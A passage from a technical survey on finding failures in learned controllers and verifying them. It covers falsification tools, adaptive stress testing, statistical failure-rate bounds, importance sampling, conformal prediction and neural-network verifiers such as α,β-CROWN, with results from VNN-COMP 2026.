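steering = 0.207η − 0.313d − 0.272

where η is the car's angle to the road and d its distance from the centreline.

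Synthify also splits up requirements and searches for violations of one part at a time. The car has four limits, two on each variable, and a search on the combined formula tends to keep finding whichever violation is easiest. In 50 searches, the established tool PSY-TaLiRo found violations of only two of the four limits. Synthify picks a limit at random 90% of the time and otherwise picks the one with the lowest robustness so far.

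Shi and colleagues compared the two tools on eight simulated systems, running ten repeats of 50 searches on each. Synthify found a violation in every search and PSY-TaLiRo in 54.5%. Nearly all of that gap comes from four systems, and PSY-TaLiRo found no violations on three of them. On a quadrotor controlled by a 440-neuron network, both tools almost always succeeded, and Synthify took 4.1 seconds to find a violation, compared with 8.3 for PSY-TaLiRo.

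The reported average speed-up of 12.8 times covers only the five systems on which PSY-TaLiRo found violations. Much of it comes from a platoon of four cars, where the time fell from 129 seconds to one. Without the platoon, the average speed-up is about three times. The 100% success rate does not measure how often learned controllers fail, because Shi and colleagues left out seven systems that had never violated their requirements.

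### Looking for the likeliest failure

A search for the lowest robustness may return a gust that no quadrotor will ever meet. Adaptive stress testing looks for the most probable run that ends in failure. In the notation used here, the problem that *Efficient Autonomy Validation in Simulation with Adaptive Stress Testing* (2019) sets out is to

maximise P(x₀, w₀, …, x_t, w_t) subject to x_t ∈ E

where E is the set of failure states, such as collisions.

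Suppose the gusts hitting a quadrotor are independent and normally distributed with mean zero. The log probability density of a gust sequence is then a constant minus half the sum of the squared gusts, measured in standard deviations. A single gust of 5 lowers it by 5²/2 = 12.5, while a steady wind, modeled as five gusts of 2 in a row, lowers it by 5 × 2²/2 = 10. The steady wind is about 12 times likelier (e^2.5), so if both crash the aircraft, engineers should hear about the steady wind first.

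The search usually uses reinforcement learning. A second learned program controls the environment and earns reward for causing a failure and for choosing likely disturbances. *Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, 2018) used the method to find the most likely near-collisions of aircraft fitted with a prototype collision-avoidance system. A variant looks for failures that occur in one system but not another, which could help a developer compare a retrained network with the previous version.

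With this reward, a program may learn to choose only likely disturbances and never cause a failure. Developers often add a hint, such as a reward for bringing the car closer to the pedestrian, but a good hint can be hard to find. *Adaptive Stress Testing without Domain Heuristics using Go-Explore* (Koren and Kochenderfer, 2020) used Go-Explore, an algorithm designed for problems with few useful rewards. Without a hint, it found failures in pedestrian-crossing scenarios that other reinforcement-learning methods could not solve.

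Even the likeliest single failure may account for only a small part of the total failure probability, which needs separate methods to estimate.

### When the search finds nothing

Yusuf and Gaaloul ran the tool S-TaLiRo on a steam condenser, a wind turbine and a car's fuel system, each with a conventional and a learned controller. For each requirement, they ran 30 searches of up to 300 iterations. On average, 26 of the 30 searches found a violation with the conventional controllers and 18 with the learned ones.

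The condenser's pressure had to stay between 87 and 87.5 from 30 to 35 seconds into the run. All 30 searches found a violation by the conventional controller, after 0.2 seconds of computing on average. For each of four learned controllers, trained with different algorithms, 24 to 29 searches found a violation, after 59 to 86 seconds. Yusuf and Gaaloul conclude that learned controllers are harder to test. But the learned controllers may also have had fewer failures to find, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

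A failed search can be misleading, as another version of the condenser shows, this one controlled by a recurrent neural network (one with memory). No tool in the 2026 competition found a violation of the same pressure requirement. One method, Part-X, also estimates the share of inputs that fail, and when tools could choose the shape of the input signal, it put the 95% upper limit on that share at zero. Yet a year earlier, the tool FReaK, which did not compete in 2026, had found violations in all ten runs, after 45 simulations on average, according to Khandait (2025), in *ARCH-COMP 2025*. The two tools may have searched different sets of inputs, but that cannot explain why Part-X also gave an upper limit of zero for a requirement on a line of cars after finding violations of it in nine of ten runs.

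A search that finds no violation shows only that the inputs it tried were safe. Because the optimizer chose those inputs, they are not a random sample, and the usual statistical bounds do not apply. Engineers can make the result more informative by planting a known fault in the controller and checking that the same search finds it.

A reported violation is much stronger evidence than a search that finds none, because anyone with the simulator can replay it. Some reports are still wrong. The organisers of one competition could not confirm certain violations reported by a tool that checks signals only at intervals and misses what happens in between. Whether a confirmed violation would also occur on the real machine depends on how closely the simulator matches that machine.

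### Why coverage is disputed

A search that finds no violation is weak evidence on its own, so testers want to measure how much of the system they have exercised. One option is to count activated neurons, since a neuron that no test has activated could hide a fault. The count also gives a test generator a target. The objection is that neurons are easy to activate, and activating them has little to do with whether the output is right. In the four-neuron voltage curve, for example, two tests activated every neuron but missed a wrong constant.

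A stricter measure counts combinations of active neurons. The curve has five such combinations, and the two tests reached two of them. A test at v = 0.95 reaches a third and exposes the error, because the faulty curve returns 0.625 of full output instead of 0.375. But the trained network that researchers compared with such a curve has 512 hidden neurons, so it has up to 2⁵¹² combinations, or about 10¹⁵⁴. Real inputs can produce only a tiny fraction of these, but that is still far too many to test one by one. Neither measure covers timing, although a correct command that arrives late can crash a quadrotor.

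Shi and colleagues measure the share of a requirement's limits that a tool can break. On average, the tool Synthify broke 83.9% of them and PSY-TaLiRo broke 35.3%. This measure is useful for comparing tools on controllers with known faults, but every tool would score zero on a perfect controller.

Zheng and colleagues object that test generators guided by a score offer no formal guarantee of coverage. They propose learning a simplified state-by-state model of the system from simulations, then generating tests that visit the model's states. Any guarantee would depend on how well the learned model matches the system.

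### When the requirement is wrong

All of these methods assume the formula is correct, and formulas are easy to get wrong. Shi and colleagues describe their pendulum as safe if its angle stays within 90 degrees *or* its rotation stays below π/2 radians per second, but the formula they tested requires both. A pendulum tilted by 10 degrees and falling at 2 radians per second is safe by the description and unsafe by the formula. They also describe their lane-keeping car as safe when it is less than 0.9 metres from the cars in front, so a car that keeps a longer distance would count as unsafe.

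Thresholds can also differ between papers, even for requirements with the same name. Khandait and colleagues limit the fuel system's air-fuel error to 0.007 in one requirement, while Yusuf and Gaaloul use 0.008. A run whose error peaks at 0.0075 violates only the first version.

A simulation can satisfy a formula without behaving as intended. Every run that starts at the moment of the trip passes F₀₋₃₀ (f ≥ 59.9), which appears to require the frequency to recover within 30 seconds. The frequency is still 60 Hz at that moment, so the robustness is at least 0.1 Hz even if the grid then collapses. A rule of the form "if a generator trips, then …" holds in every simulation in which no generator trips. A formula with a time window also misses violations outside that window, as with the car that peaked at 119.6 within its 20-second window and passed 120 shortly afterwards.

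Missing requirements are the hardest to notice. The formula for Shi and colleagues' quadrotor limits two angles to 90 degrees each but does not limit height. Their model has only two state variables, neither of which is height, so no search on it could detect a crash into the ground. G₀₋₃₀ (f ≥ 59.5) has a similar gap, because a grid whose frequency falls to 59.55 Hz and stays there satisfies it.

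Learned controllers can make such gaps worse. In their study of 62 controllers, Yusuf and Gaaloul warn that engineers can no longer trace signal limits to a part of the design when those limits exist only in the training process.

Existing rulebooks can supply missing requirements. Zheng and colleagues used GPT-4 to turn the Texas traffic handbook into driving scenarios, with several stages of checks to catch the language model's mistakes. In simulation, one driving system failed to stop at a stop sign, another hit the car in front and a third did not react to a pedestrian crossing the road.

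Falsification can also help engineers debug the requirement itself. They can check whether the behaviour in each counterexample is really unacceptable. They can also search for runs that satisfy the formula but behave badly in some other way, for example by looking for the passing run with the lowest final frequency. In the grid example, this search would soon find the run that settles at 59.55 Hz.

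## Estimating failure rates from simulated and physical trials

To estimate how often a controller fails in normal use, engineers draw the conditions of each trial at random from those the machine will face, instead of searching for conditions that make it fail. They then count the failures and work out which true failure rates could plausibly have produced that count.

### From a count to a bound

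Suppose a robot succeeds in 18 of 20 trials. The observed success rate is 90%, but a worse robot could have been lucky. If each trial succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least 18 successes is

190p¹⁸(1 − p)² + 20p¹⁹(1 − p) + p²⁰

The 95% lower bound is the value of p that makes this chance exactly 5%. The chance is 4.3% at p = 0.71 and 5.3% at p = 0.72, so the bound is just under 0.72. The trials therefore support only the claim that the success rate is at least about 72%. Even 20 successes in 20 trials would raise that bound only to 86%.

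This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k failures in N trials, the matching upper bound on the failure probability is the p that solves

Σ C(N, j) pʲ (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ʲ = 0.05, summing over j = 0, …, k

If N trials produce no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/N), or roughly 3/N. This is the 3/λ rule counted in trials instead of hours. Showing a failure rate of at most 5% takes 59 trials with no failures, or 93 trials with one failure. The bound is exact in the sense that it is wrong at most 5% of the time for any N and any true failure rate. The common plus-or-minus formula based on the normal distribution has no such guarantee and works worst near 0% and 100%, where safety claims usually lie.

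Comparing two controllers takes many more trials. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) gives the example of two pancake-making policies, one with 15 successes in 18 trials and the other with 11 in 17. If all success rates are equally plausible beforehand, these results imply an 89% chance that the first policy is better. *Physical AI* (2026) reports that testers need about 356 trials of each policy to reliably tell a 60% success rate from a 70% one. It also describes a sequential test that lets testers stop early without raising the error rate, which saves up to 32% of the trials.

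### What counts as a trial

The formula assumes that trials are independent and that conditions do not drift. *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* (Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues, 2024) notes that it is easy to violate these assumptions by running trials until enough have gone well, or by testing while the light changes at sunset. It recommends fixing the number of trials and the rule for choosing starting conditions before testing begins.

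Testers also have to define failure so that a useless controller fails. A robot that ends every task immediately never breaks a safety limit. *CORE-RL* (GS, Ravi and colleagues, 2026) therefore counts a run as failed if the controller misses its goal or commits more safety violations than allowed. Its method is for buyers who can only send states to a controller and read its actions. The buyer runs the controller in simulation with different amounts of sensor and actuator noise, then approves the noise levels at which the upper bound on the failure probability is below a chosen limit. The approved levels form the controller's operating domain.

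Testing a controller at many noise levels may produce some wrong approvals. If the controller were too unreliable at all 100 points of a grid, separate tests at 90% confidence could still approve it at up to ten points on average. A buyer who wants 90% confidence in the whole map needs a stricter test at each point.

### Voltage and comfort limits

In energy systems, a failure is often a violated limit. *PowerZooJax* (2026), a simulated power-system benchmark, counts how many of the 48 steps in an episode violate a voltage limit. In conditions like those in training, the network had almost no violations with the learned controllers, but it also had almost none without any control, which shows that the conditions were easy.

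Testing under tighter voltage limits revealed differences between the methods that testing under the original limits would have missed. The best learned controllers averaged 4.91 violating steps per episode, compared with 5.97 for a conventional voltage rule and 8.73 with no control. A learned controller trained with an explicit constraint averaged 7.94, worse than the conventional rule.

These averages are not yet failure probabilities. Steps in the same episode share weather and demand, so 100 episodes without a violation count as 100 independent trials rather than 4,800. They support a claim that at most 3% of episodes contain a violation.

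An, Ding and Du (2024), in *Go Beyond Black-box Policies*, turned a learned heating and cooling controller into a decision tree and used a learned building model to estimate how often the temperature would still be in the comfort range one step later. The estimates were 94.6% for Pittsburgh and 95.1% for Tucson. The precision of such estimates depends on the sample size. With 95 successes in 100 independent trials, the one-sided 95% lower confidence bound on the success rate is about 90%, while with 9,500 in 10,000 it is 94.6%.

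An and colleagues argue that checking one step is equivalent to checking a longer run, since any run that leaves the comfort range must do so at some step. This is true for a controller that never fails, but the probability of staying in range is lower over a run than over one step. If each 15-minute step independently had a 95% chance of staying in range, the chance of staying in range for a full eight-hour day would be only 19%. They also checked every branch of the tree and found 88 in the Tucson version that would not have called for heat in a cold room. Random trials might have missed some of these.

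Results from different buildings are hard to compare because researchers define comfort differently. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* cites one controller that stayed within 1.2 °C of the set temperature and another that kept the predicted share of dissatisfied occupants below 10%. It recommends stating the limit and reporting violations in the same terms as the guarantee.

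### Simulating rare failures

A simulated trial takes few resources, but estimating the probability of a rare failure can take more trials than even a large computing budget allows. If a failure has probability p, the estimate of p from N random runs has a relative variance of (1 − p)/(pN), as *Sequential Monte Carlo for Resilient Networks* (2026) sets out. Estimating a probability of one in a million with a relative standard error of 10% therefore takes about 100 million runs.

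Importance sampling makes failures more common in the simulation and then corrects for having done so. Let μ(x) be the probability density of the disturbance x in real use and q(x) the density from which the engineers sample. The estimate is

p̂ = (1/N) Σ ℓ(xᵢ) μ(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ)

where ℓ is 1 if the run fails and 0 otherwise. Each failure counts for less than one to the extent that the engineers made it more likely.

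Suppose gusts follow a normal distribution with mean zero, and a quadrotor crashes whenever a gust exceeds four standard deviations. The crash probability is 3.2 × 10⁻⁵, so plain simulation needs about 3.2 million runs to estimate it with a 10% relative standard error. If the engineers shift the mean to four standard deviations, about half of the runs crash. They then weight each crash by the ratio of the original probability density to the shifted one, so a crash at 4.2 standard deviations has a weight of e^(8 − 4 × 4.2) = 0.00015. With this method, about 450 runs give the same standard error.

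Sampling from q can miss some kinds of failure. For example, if equally strong gusts from the opposite direction also crash the aircraft, the new samples will almost never include one. The estimate will then be half the true value, but the results will look just as consistent as before.

A common safeguard is to draw only a share α of the samples from the special distribution and the rest from μ, which keeps every weight below 1/(1 − α). In *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026) used this mixture to derive an upper bound that holds for a finite number of runs. They tested it on a simulated quadrotor that had to stay within a height range under a conventional controller. The true failure probability was about 1.37%. With a million runs and α = 0.15, their upper bound was 1.38%, compared with 1.43% from the binomial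 method. The gain was small, partly because their map of the failure region missed some failures.

Splitting needs no special distribution. Engineers place levels between normal operation and failure, save the simulator's state whenever a run reaches the next level, and start new runs from the saved states. If S_k of the M runs at stage k reach the next level, the estimate is

p̂ = (S₀/M) × (S₁/M) × … × (S_{K−1}/M)

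For a grid whose frequency must stay above 59.5 Hz, the levels might be 59.8, 59.7, 59.6 and 59.5 Hz. Suppose each stage has 1,000 runs, and 100, 80, 50 and 50 of them reach the next level. The estimated failure probability is 0.1 × 0.08 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2 × 10⁻⁵, from 4,000 runs. The same number of plain runs would most likely have produced no failures.

The splitting estimate is unbiased under ideal independent sampling, according to *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control* (2026). Its efficiency depends heavily on where engineers place the levels, as *A Taxonomy of Distance Metrics for Time-Sensitive Importance Splitting* (2026) notes. Splitting also needs disturbances that stay random after the restart, since otherwise all copies of a saved state behave identically. It helps little when a failure happens in one jump, such as when a relay disconnects a whole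 plant.

Both methods reduce the number of runs, but neither corrects a wrong model of the disturbances. If real gusts in the quadrotor example were 10% stronger than assumed, crashes would be more than four times as likely.

### Conformal prediction

Engineers may want a limit on how badly the next run could go, rather than a failure rate. Conformal prediction gives one without assuming any particular probability distribution. For a quadrotor with a learned controller, it works as follows:

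1. Fly n calibration runs and give each a score, such as the largest distance between the aircraft and its planned path.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − δ)⌉, where δ is the acceptable chance of error and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up.
3. Use that score as the limit for the next run.

With 99 runs and δ = 0.05, k is 95. If the 95th smallest score is 0.42 metres, the next flight has at least a 95% probability of staying within 0.42 metres of its path. This holds if the new flight is like the others, because its score is then equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, and 95 of those places are at or below the limit.

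The "+ 1" matters for small samples. *Conformal Signal Temporal Logic for Robust Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026) omits it from the quantile. For a 95% target and 20 runs, that would mean taking the 19th score, which guarantees only 19/21, or about 90%. With fewer than 19 runs, no observed score can support a 95% guarantee.

Scores can also measure prediction error, which is how engineers use the method for run-time alarms. When a safety argument depends on two conformal limits holding at once, their error probabilities add up, so two 95% limits hold together at least 90% of the time. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) combines limits this way for a controller derived from data.

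The 95% is an average over calibration sets and new runs. A controller could exceed the limit on every windy day and still meet the guarantee if windy days made up less than 5% of days. The guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which means that the joint probability of the calibration runs and the new run doesn't depend on their order. A retrained controller or a new season breaks this condition. Engineers can widen the limit to allow for a moderate change, but they first need to bound the size of the change.

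Power grid operators cannot fully simulate every possible line outage after each control action, so they use a quick approximation to decide which outages to skip. In *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift*, Manoharan (2026) used past data to set the threshold so that at most 15% of the skipped outages would overload a line. The guarantee failed on two of three test grids when conditions became more stressed, with the share reaching 50% to 86%. A version that adjusted its threshold over time did better but still exceeded the 15% limit on both grids.

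A controller can cause this shift itself by moving the grid into states that earlier operators avoided. To address this, Manoharan fully simulates a small random sample of the outages after each action and applies the exact binomial bound to the results. At 95% confidence, for instance, 19 sampled outages without an overload support the 15% limit. This version stayed within the limit on all three grids and avoided 29% to 75% of the full simulations. Manoharan tested it with an optimization-based controller, not a learned one. The 15% limit is also far looser than the N-1 rule, so the method cannot replace a full check where one is required.

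### Correcting simulations with physical trials

Physical trials are slow because someone has to reset the scene and record each result. Simulations are fast but may be systematically wrong, and running more of them reduces random error without correcting the systematic error. Engineers can combine the two by using a few physical trials to measure the simulator's average error.

Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, simulate n + N randomly drawn situations and repeat a random n of them on the real robot. If Y is the real score and f the simulated one, the estimate is

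μ̂ = (1/n) Σ (Yᵢ − fᵢ) + (1/(n + N)) Σ fⱼ

The first sum covers only the n pairs, and the second covers all the simulations. Suppose 760 simulations average 0.70, and the 60 with a real counterpart average 0.65 in simulation and 0.55 in reality. The estimate is (0.55 − 0.65) + 0.70 = 0.60. A poor simulator widens the interval but does not bias the estimate, because the simulator's average cancels out.

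The interval narrows only if Y − f varies less than Y does. When real and simulated scores have the same variance, their correlation must be above 0.5 for this to happen.

Badithela and colleagues tested a robot arm whose controller had learned from 200 demonstrations of putting a tomato on a plate. They gave it other objects, mostly toy kitchen items, and scored partial success between 0 and 1. Each of the 60 real evaluations was the average of five attempts with one object. Real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. Adding 700 simulated objects narrowed the 90% interval from 0.187 to 0.16. Without simulation, an interval that narrow would have taken about 80 real evaluations, so the simulations saved more than 25% of the physical trials.

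They also tested π₀, a general-purpose robot model that they had fine-tuned on seven objects. With a correlation of 0.59, the method reduced the number of physical trials needed by more than 20%. After they removed the hardest of four starting positions, the correlation fell to about −0.05 and the method no longer reduced the number of trials. Developers can check the correlation on a small number of pairs before running a large simulation campaign.

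The method needs matching real and simulated trials, which a developer may not have if the physical tests used an earlier version of the controller. *X4Val* (2026) instead trains a network to predict real results from unpaired data, then uses the predictions to reduce the variance of the estimate.

### Robots that follow written instructions

π₀ is a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and a written instruction into motion. Proof methods need a precise description of the allowed inputs. A single colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains more than 150,000 numbers, and nobody has a formula for every image of a kitchen or every way to ask for a cup. Trials therefore carry most of the weight.

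Physical trials are often few. In *VoLo* (2026), the model π₀.₅ completed six of 42 real-robot trials across 14 tasks, which gives a 95% interval of about 7% to 28% for its success rate. Each task had only three trials, and even three successes would support a lower bound of just 37% on the success rate for that task. *VoLo* also tested three versions of its own system and claims no significant difference between them because their intervals overlapped so much.

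The effects of changing a scene can be hard to predict. Vincent and colleagues tested a camera-guided robot that had learned to pour ice from a red cup. It succeeded in 38 of 50 trials with unfamiliar objects on the table, but only 4 of 50 when one of those objects was also red. The 95% lower bounds on its success rate were 64.1% and 3.5%, respectively. The researchers also recoloured objects or backgrounds in five simulated tasks. Performance dropped sharply in two tasks and hardly changed in the others, with no obvious reason for the difference. Unlike vision-language-action models, these controllers took no written instructions, but both rely on camera images.

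Badithela and colleagues compared π₀'s performance in two simulators with different lighting and found a correlation of 0.97. The lighting hardly affected which trials went well, but it could still have lowered performance uniformly. The result is also weak evidence about real lighting, which changes shadows and reflections in ways that a simulator may not reproduce.

Vincent and colleagues reanalysed earlier language trials of the vision-language-action model RT-2, which tested its understanding of symbols, its reasoning and its recognition of people. RT-2 beat a rival in all three, with intervals that did not overlap. These tests show whether a robot can handle new ideas. Testers would have to rephrase the same request in a fixed scene to find out whether it copes with new wording.

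Five kinds of lighting, 20 objects and ten phrasings of an instruction make 1,000 test cases. A random sample of 100 gives a valid binomial bound on the average success rate but little information about any one case. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) instead uses a statistical model to choose each trial, varying the camera angle, table height and object position within a budget of 100 trials. This can show where a robot performs poorly, but the binomial bound does not apply to trials chosen this way.

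### The October 2026 research agenda

Because trials alone cannot cover so many cases, some researchers want to change how engineers build these systems. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for machines that use foundation models, which are large general-purpose networks such as vision-language-action models. It proposes that the foundation model help build an explicit description of the scene instead of controlling the machine directly. The description would list objects and their positions, with the model's level of certainty for each. Conventional software could then check plans against this description, and a simpler verified controller would take over if the checks failed.

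In this design, testers would measure the coverage of trials by the objects, relationships and hazards they had tested, and use the failures to set the thresholds at which the backup controller takes over. The agenda treats those thresholds as empirical evidence, not as guarantees.

It identifies four open problems:

- **Requirements.** Language models can draft precise specifications from regulations and accident reports, but something else has to check the drafts.
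- **Faithful descriptions.** If the description omits a pedestrian, software can reason flawlessly about it and still cause a collision.
- **Combining evidence.** Proofs, failure rates and field data rest on different assumptions, so the agenda advises against merging them into one confidence score.
- **Updates.** Developers need to know which evidence remains valid after they replace a model or the environment changes.

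The agenda would begin with tasks whose results a separate program can check, such as translating requirements into formal specifications. It would then move to whole systems assembled from checked parts, then to certified autonomous machines, and finally to direct proofs about foundation models, starting with small ones that act as safety filters.

The agenda includes no experiment that tests the complete design. Today's vision-language-action robots do not fit the design well because they turn images into motion without producing a description that other software could check. Developers would have to add such a description, which might make the robots less skilled or slower, or rely on a supervisor that monitors only the robot's movements.

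## Proving properties of a neural network on its own

Many learned controllers read only a few measurements rather than camera images and written instructions. For these controllers, engineers can specify a range for each measurement and try to prove that the network's output is acceptable for every combination of measurements within those ranges. Such a proof does not cover how the plant responds to the output.

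The standard question is whether F(x) > 0 for every x in a box B, which sets a range for each input. F combines the network with the arithmetic that expresses the requirement as one number. The oldest benchmark, ACAS Xu, has 45 small networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Each network takes five numbers, such as the distance to the other aircraft, and scores five possible actions, and the action with the lowest score becomes the advice. One requirement is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. B is the set of distances, angles and speeds that fit this description, and F is the score of "clear of conflict" minus the lowest of the other four scores.

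Everett (2021), in *Neural Network Verification in Control*, treats the question as the optimization problem of finding the smallest value of F in the box. If that value is positive, the requirement holds. Otherwise, the x that produces it is a counterexample.

### Exact encodings

Once training has fixed the weights, every step in a ReLU network is linear except the ReLUs themselves. Let z be the sum that enters a ReLU and y its output. A satisfiability solver, which searches for values that meet a list of logical and arithmetic conditions, can treat the neuron as a choice between two cases:

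(z ≤ 0 and y = 0) or (z ≥ 0 and y = z)

The engineer adds the network's linear equations, the limits of the box and the condition F(x) ≤ 0, which is the opposite of the requirement. Any values that meet all these conditions are a counterexample. If the solver shows that no such values exist, the requirement holds.

Mixed-integer programming replaces the two cases with a variable a that can only be 0 or 1. If z can range from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, four inequalities describe the neuron:

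y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ ua, y ≤ z − ℓ(1 − a)

Setting a = 1 forces y = z, and a = 0 forces y = 0. A neuron whose z keeps the same sign throughout the box does not need the variable a. In the four-neuron voltage curve, for example, only the neuron ReLU(0.90 − v) can switch while v lies between 0.85 and 0.95. With a = 1, the voltage is at most 0.90 and the output q is 1. With a = 0, the voltage is at least 0.90 and q falls to 0.375 at v = 0.95. The exact minimum of q over this range is therefore 0.375.

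The number of combinations can double with every neuron that can switch, so 30 such neurons can produce more than a billion. Solvers discard many combinations at once by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which leaves a linear program. The last two inequalities then reduce to y ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ), a straight-line upper bound that faster methods also use.

No known method can quickly verify every neural network. Verification is NP-complete even for simple networks, as Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*. A counterexample is quick to check, but finding one can be as hard as solving any problem whose solutions are quick to check. One such problem is 3-SAT, which involves deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause in a list, such as "A or not B or C".

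A network with one hidden layer can encode this puzzle. Let each variable be an input between 0 and 1, with 1 for true. The neuron ReLU(B − A − C) outputs 1 if the example clause is false and 0 if it is true. With one such neuron per clause, the outputs add up to zero only when every clause is true. To exclude values such as 0.5, the network also adds up ReLU(A) − ReLU(2A − 1) over all variables, which gives zero only when every variable is exactly 0 or 1. A verifier that could always quickly decide whether both totals can be zero at the same time would also solve every 3-SAT puzzle quickly.

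### Bounding the output

Most verifiers avoid much of this search by computing guaranteed bounds on F. Consider F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) for x between −1 and 1. Each neuron's output lies between 0 and 1, so adding the two intervals gives [0, 2]. But F(x) = |x|, so its range is [0, 1]. Adding the intervals gives a loose bound because it doesn't account for both neurons having the same input x, which prevents them from both outputting 1.

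Linear bounds preserve this connection by enclosing each neuron between two straight lines. If z can range from ℓ < 0 to u > 0, then

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − ℓ)/(u − ℓ)

for any slope α between 0 and 1. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is itself a straight line and needs no approximation. In the example, ℓ = −1 and u = 1, so the upper lines are 0.5x + 0.5 and −0.5x + 0.5. They add up to 1. With α = 0, the lower lines add up to 0. The bound is now [0, 1], which is exact.

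The tool α,β-CROWN applies this idea to deep networks. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how it works backwards from the output to find a lower bound on F:

1. Write F as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last layer.
2. Replace each neuron with one of its lines: the lower line if its weight is positive, the upper line if its weight is negative.
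3. Substitute the weights of that layer, so that the bound depends on the neurons one layer earlier. Repeat until only the inputs remain.
4. The result has the form F(x) ≥ a·x + b. To find its minimum over the box, set each input with a positive coefficient to its lower limit and each input with a negative coefficient to its upper limit.

The lines require limits ℓ and u for every neuron, which the tool can find by running the same procedure with that neuron as the output. One backward pass takes about as long as computing a gradient. The method also handles sines, products and other functions with known enclosing lines, so F can include a model of the plant's physics.

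The choice of α matters. Suppose the voltage curve must never give a negative q while v lies between 0.85 and 1.00. Two neurons can switch, ReLU(0.98 − v) and ReLU(0.90 − v), and the other two output zero. The linear bound is

0.08q ≥ α(0.98 − v) − (1.00 − v)/3

With α = 0, this guarantees q ≥ −0.625, the same as plain intervals. With α = 1, it guarantees q ≥ −0.25. The best slope, α = 1/3, guarantees q ≥ −0.083. The "α" in α,β-CROWN refers to adjusting these slopes by gradient ascent until the bound is as tight as possible. Even the best slope fails to prove the requirement, because its bound is still below the true minimum of zero.

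### Splitting the box

When a bound is too loose, the verifier can divide the box and bound each part separately. For the curve, halving the voltage range at 0.925 is enough to prove q ≥ 0. Below 0.925, ReLU(0.98 − v) is always active, and the linear bound gives q ≥ 0.6875. Above it, ReLU(0.90 − v) is always zero, and the one remaining neuron cannot output a negative number, so q ≥ 0.

Splitting the input box can also make plain intervals exact. For F(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), we can split the input box [−1, 1] at 0. Between −1 and 0, ReLU(x) is zero and ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1. Between 0 and 1, ReLU(−x) is zero and ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1. The interval for F is therefore [0, 1] on both halves.

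Branch and bound repeats this process. It discards every box on which the bound proves the requirement, halves the others and continues until none remain. The running time depends heavily on the number of inputs. Halving each of a quadrotor's 12 state variables once makes 4,096 boxes, and halving them all again makes almost 17 million. A graphics processor can bound tens of thousands of boxes at once, but a tighter bound that needs less splitting often saves more time.

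The choice of which input to split therefore matters. The simplest rule is to split the input with the widest range. Another is to split the input with the largest |aᵢ|(uᵢ − ℓᵢ), where aᵢ is the input's coefficient in the linear bound and uᵢ − ℓᵢ is its range. An input with a range of 2 and a coefficient of 0.1 scores 0.2, while one with a range of 0.5 and a coefficient of 3 scores 1.5. The second rule splits the narrower input because that input affects the bound more. Li and colleagues often prefer this rule, though it does not always help.

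Networks that take images as input have too many inputs to split on, so verifiers split on neurons instead. They consider the cases z ≤ 0 and z ≥ 0 separately, because the neuron is linear in each. The "β" in α,β-CROWN refers to how the tool uses the extra condition each case provides. When z ≤ 0, adding βz with β ≥ 0 to F cannot raise it, so a lower bound on the sum is also a lower bound on F. The tool adjusts β to make that bound as high as possible.

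### Attack, bound, split

In control problems, α,β-CROWN usually starts by looking for a counterexample. It follows the gradient of F downhill from many starting points and moves any point that leaves the box back inside. If this attack fails, the tool computes the linear bounds once for the whole box. If the bounds are inconclusive, it starts branch and bound and also attacks the resulting smaller boxes, where counterexamples may be easier to find.

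The tool returns "verified", "falsified" or "unknown". "Unknown" usually means that the tool ran out of time. It should not count as a weak form of "verified", because the remaining boxes are the ones on which the tool could not prove the requirement.

### The 2026 competition

Researchers compare verifiers in a yearly competition. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports the latest results. Thirteen tools took part, and the main track had 3,373 queries, each with its own time limit. Tools gained 10 points for each correct answer and lost 150 for each wrong one. The table shows seven of the tools.

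| Tool | Proved | Falsified | Total solved | Counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,982 | 1,182 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 1,947 | 1,161 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,586 | 1,093 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,639 | 998 | 2,637 | 94 |
| SuperSimple | 544 | 1,007 | 1,551 | 14 |
| nnenum | 683 | 695 | 1,378 | 58 |
| Agate | 254 | 0 | 254 | 955 |

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the queries. Vibecheck came close, although its developers had created it in two months by having the AI coding tool Claude Code write it. SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry, shows how far the first two stages go alone, since it attacks and computes bounds but never splits. It found 85% as many counterexamples as α,β-CROWN but only 27% as many proofs. Part of the gap may come from hardware, as SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor.

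The networks ranged from 100 parameters to 138 million, but size was a poor predictor of difficulty. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 queries on the largest network, an image classifier, though some of them changed only a single pixel. It solved 123 of 200 queries on two small vision transformers with about 70,000 parameters each, in a benchmark that excluded queries a simple bound could settle. It solved 38 of 60 in another set, which was chosen partly because the tool had performed poorly on it before.

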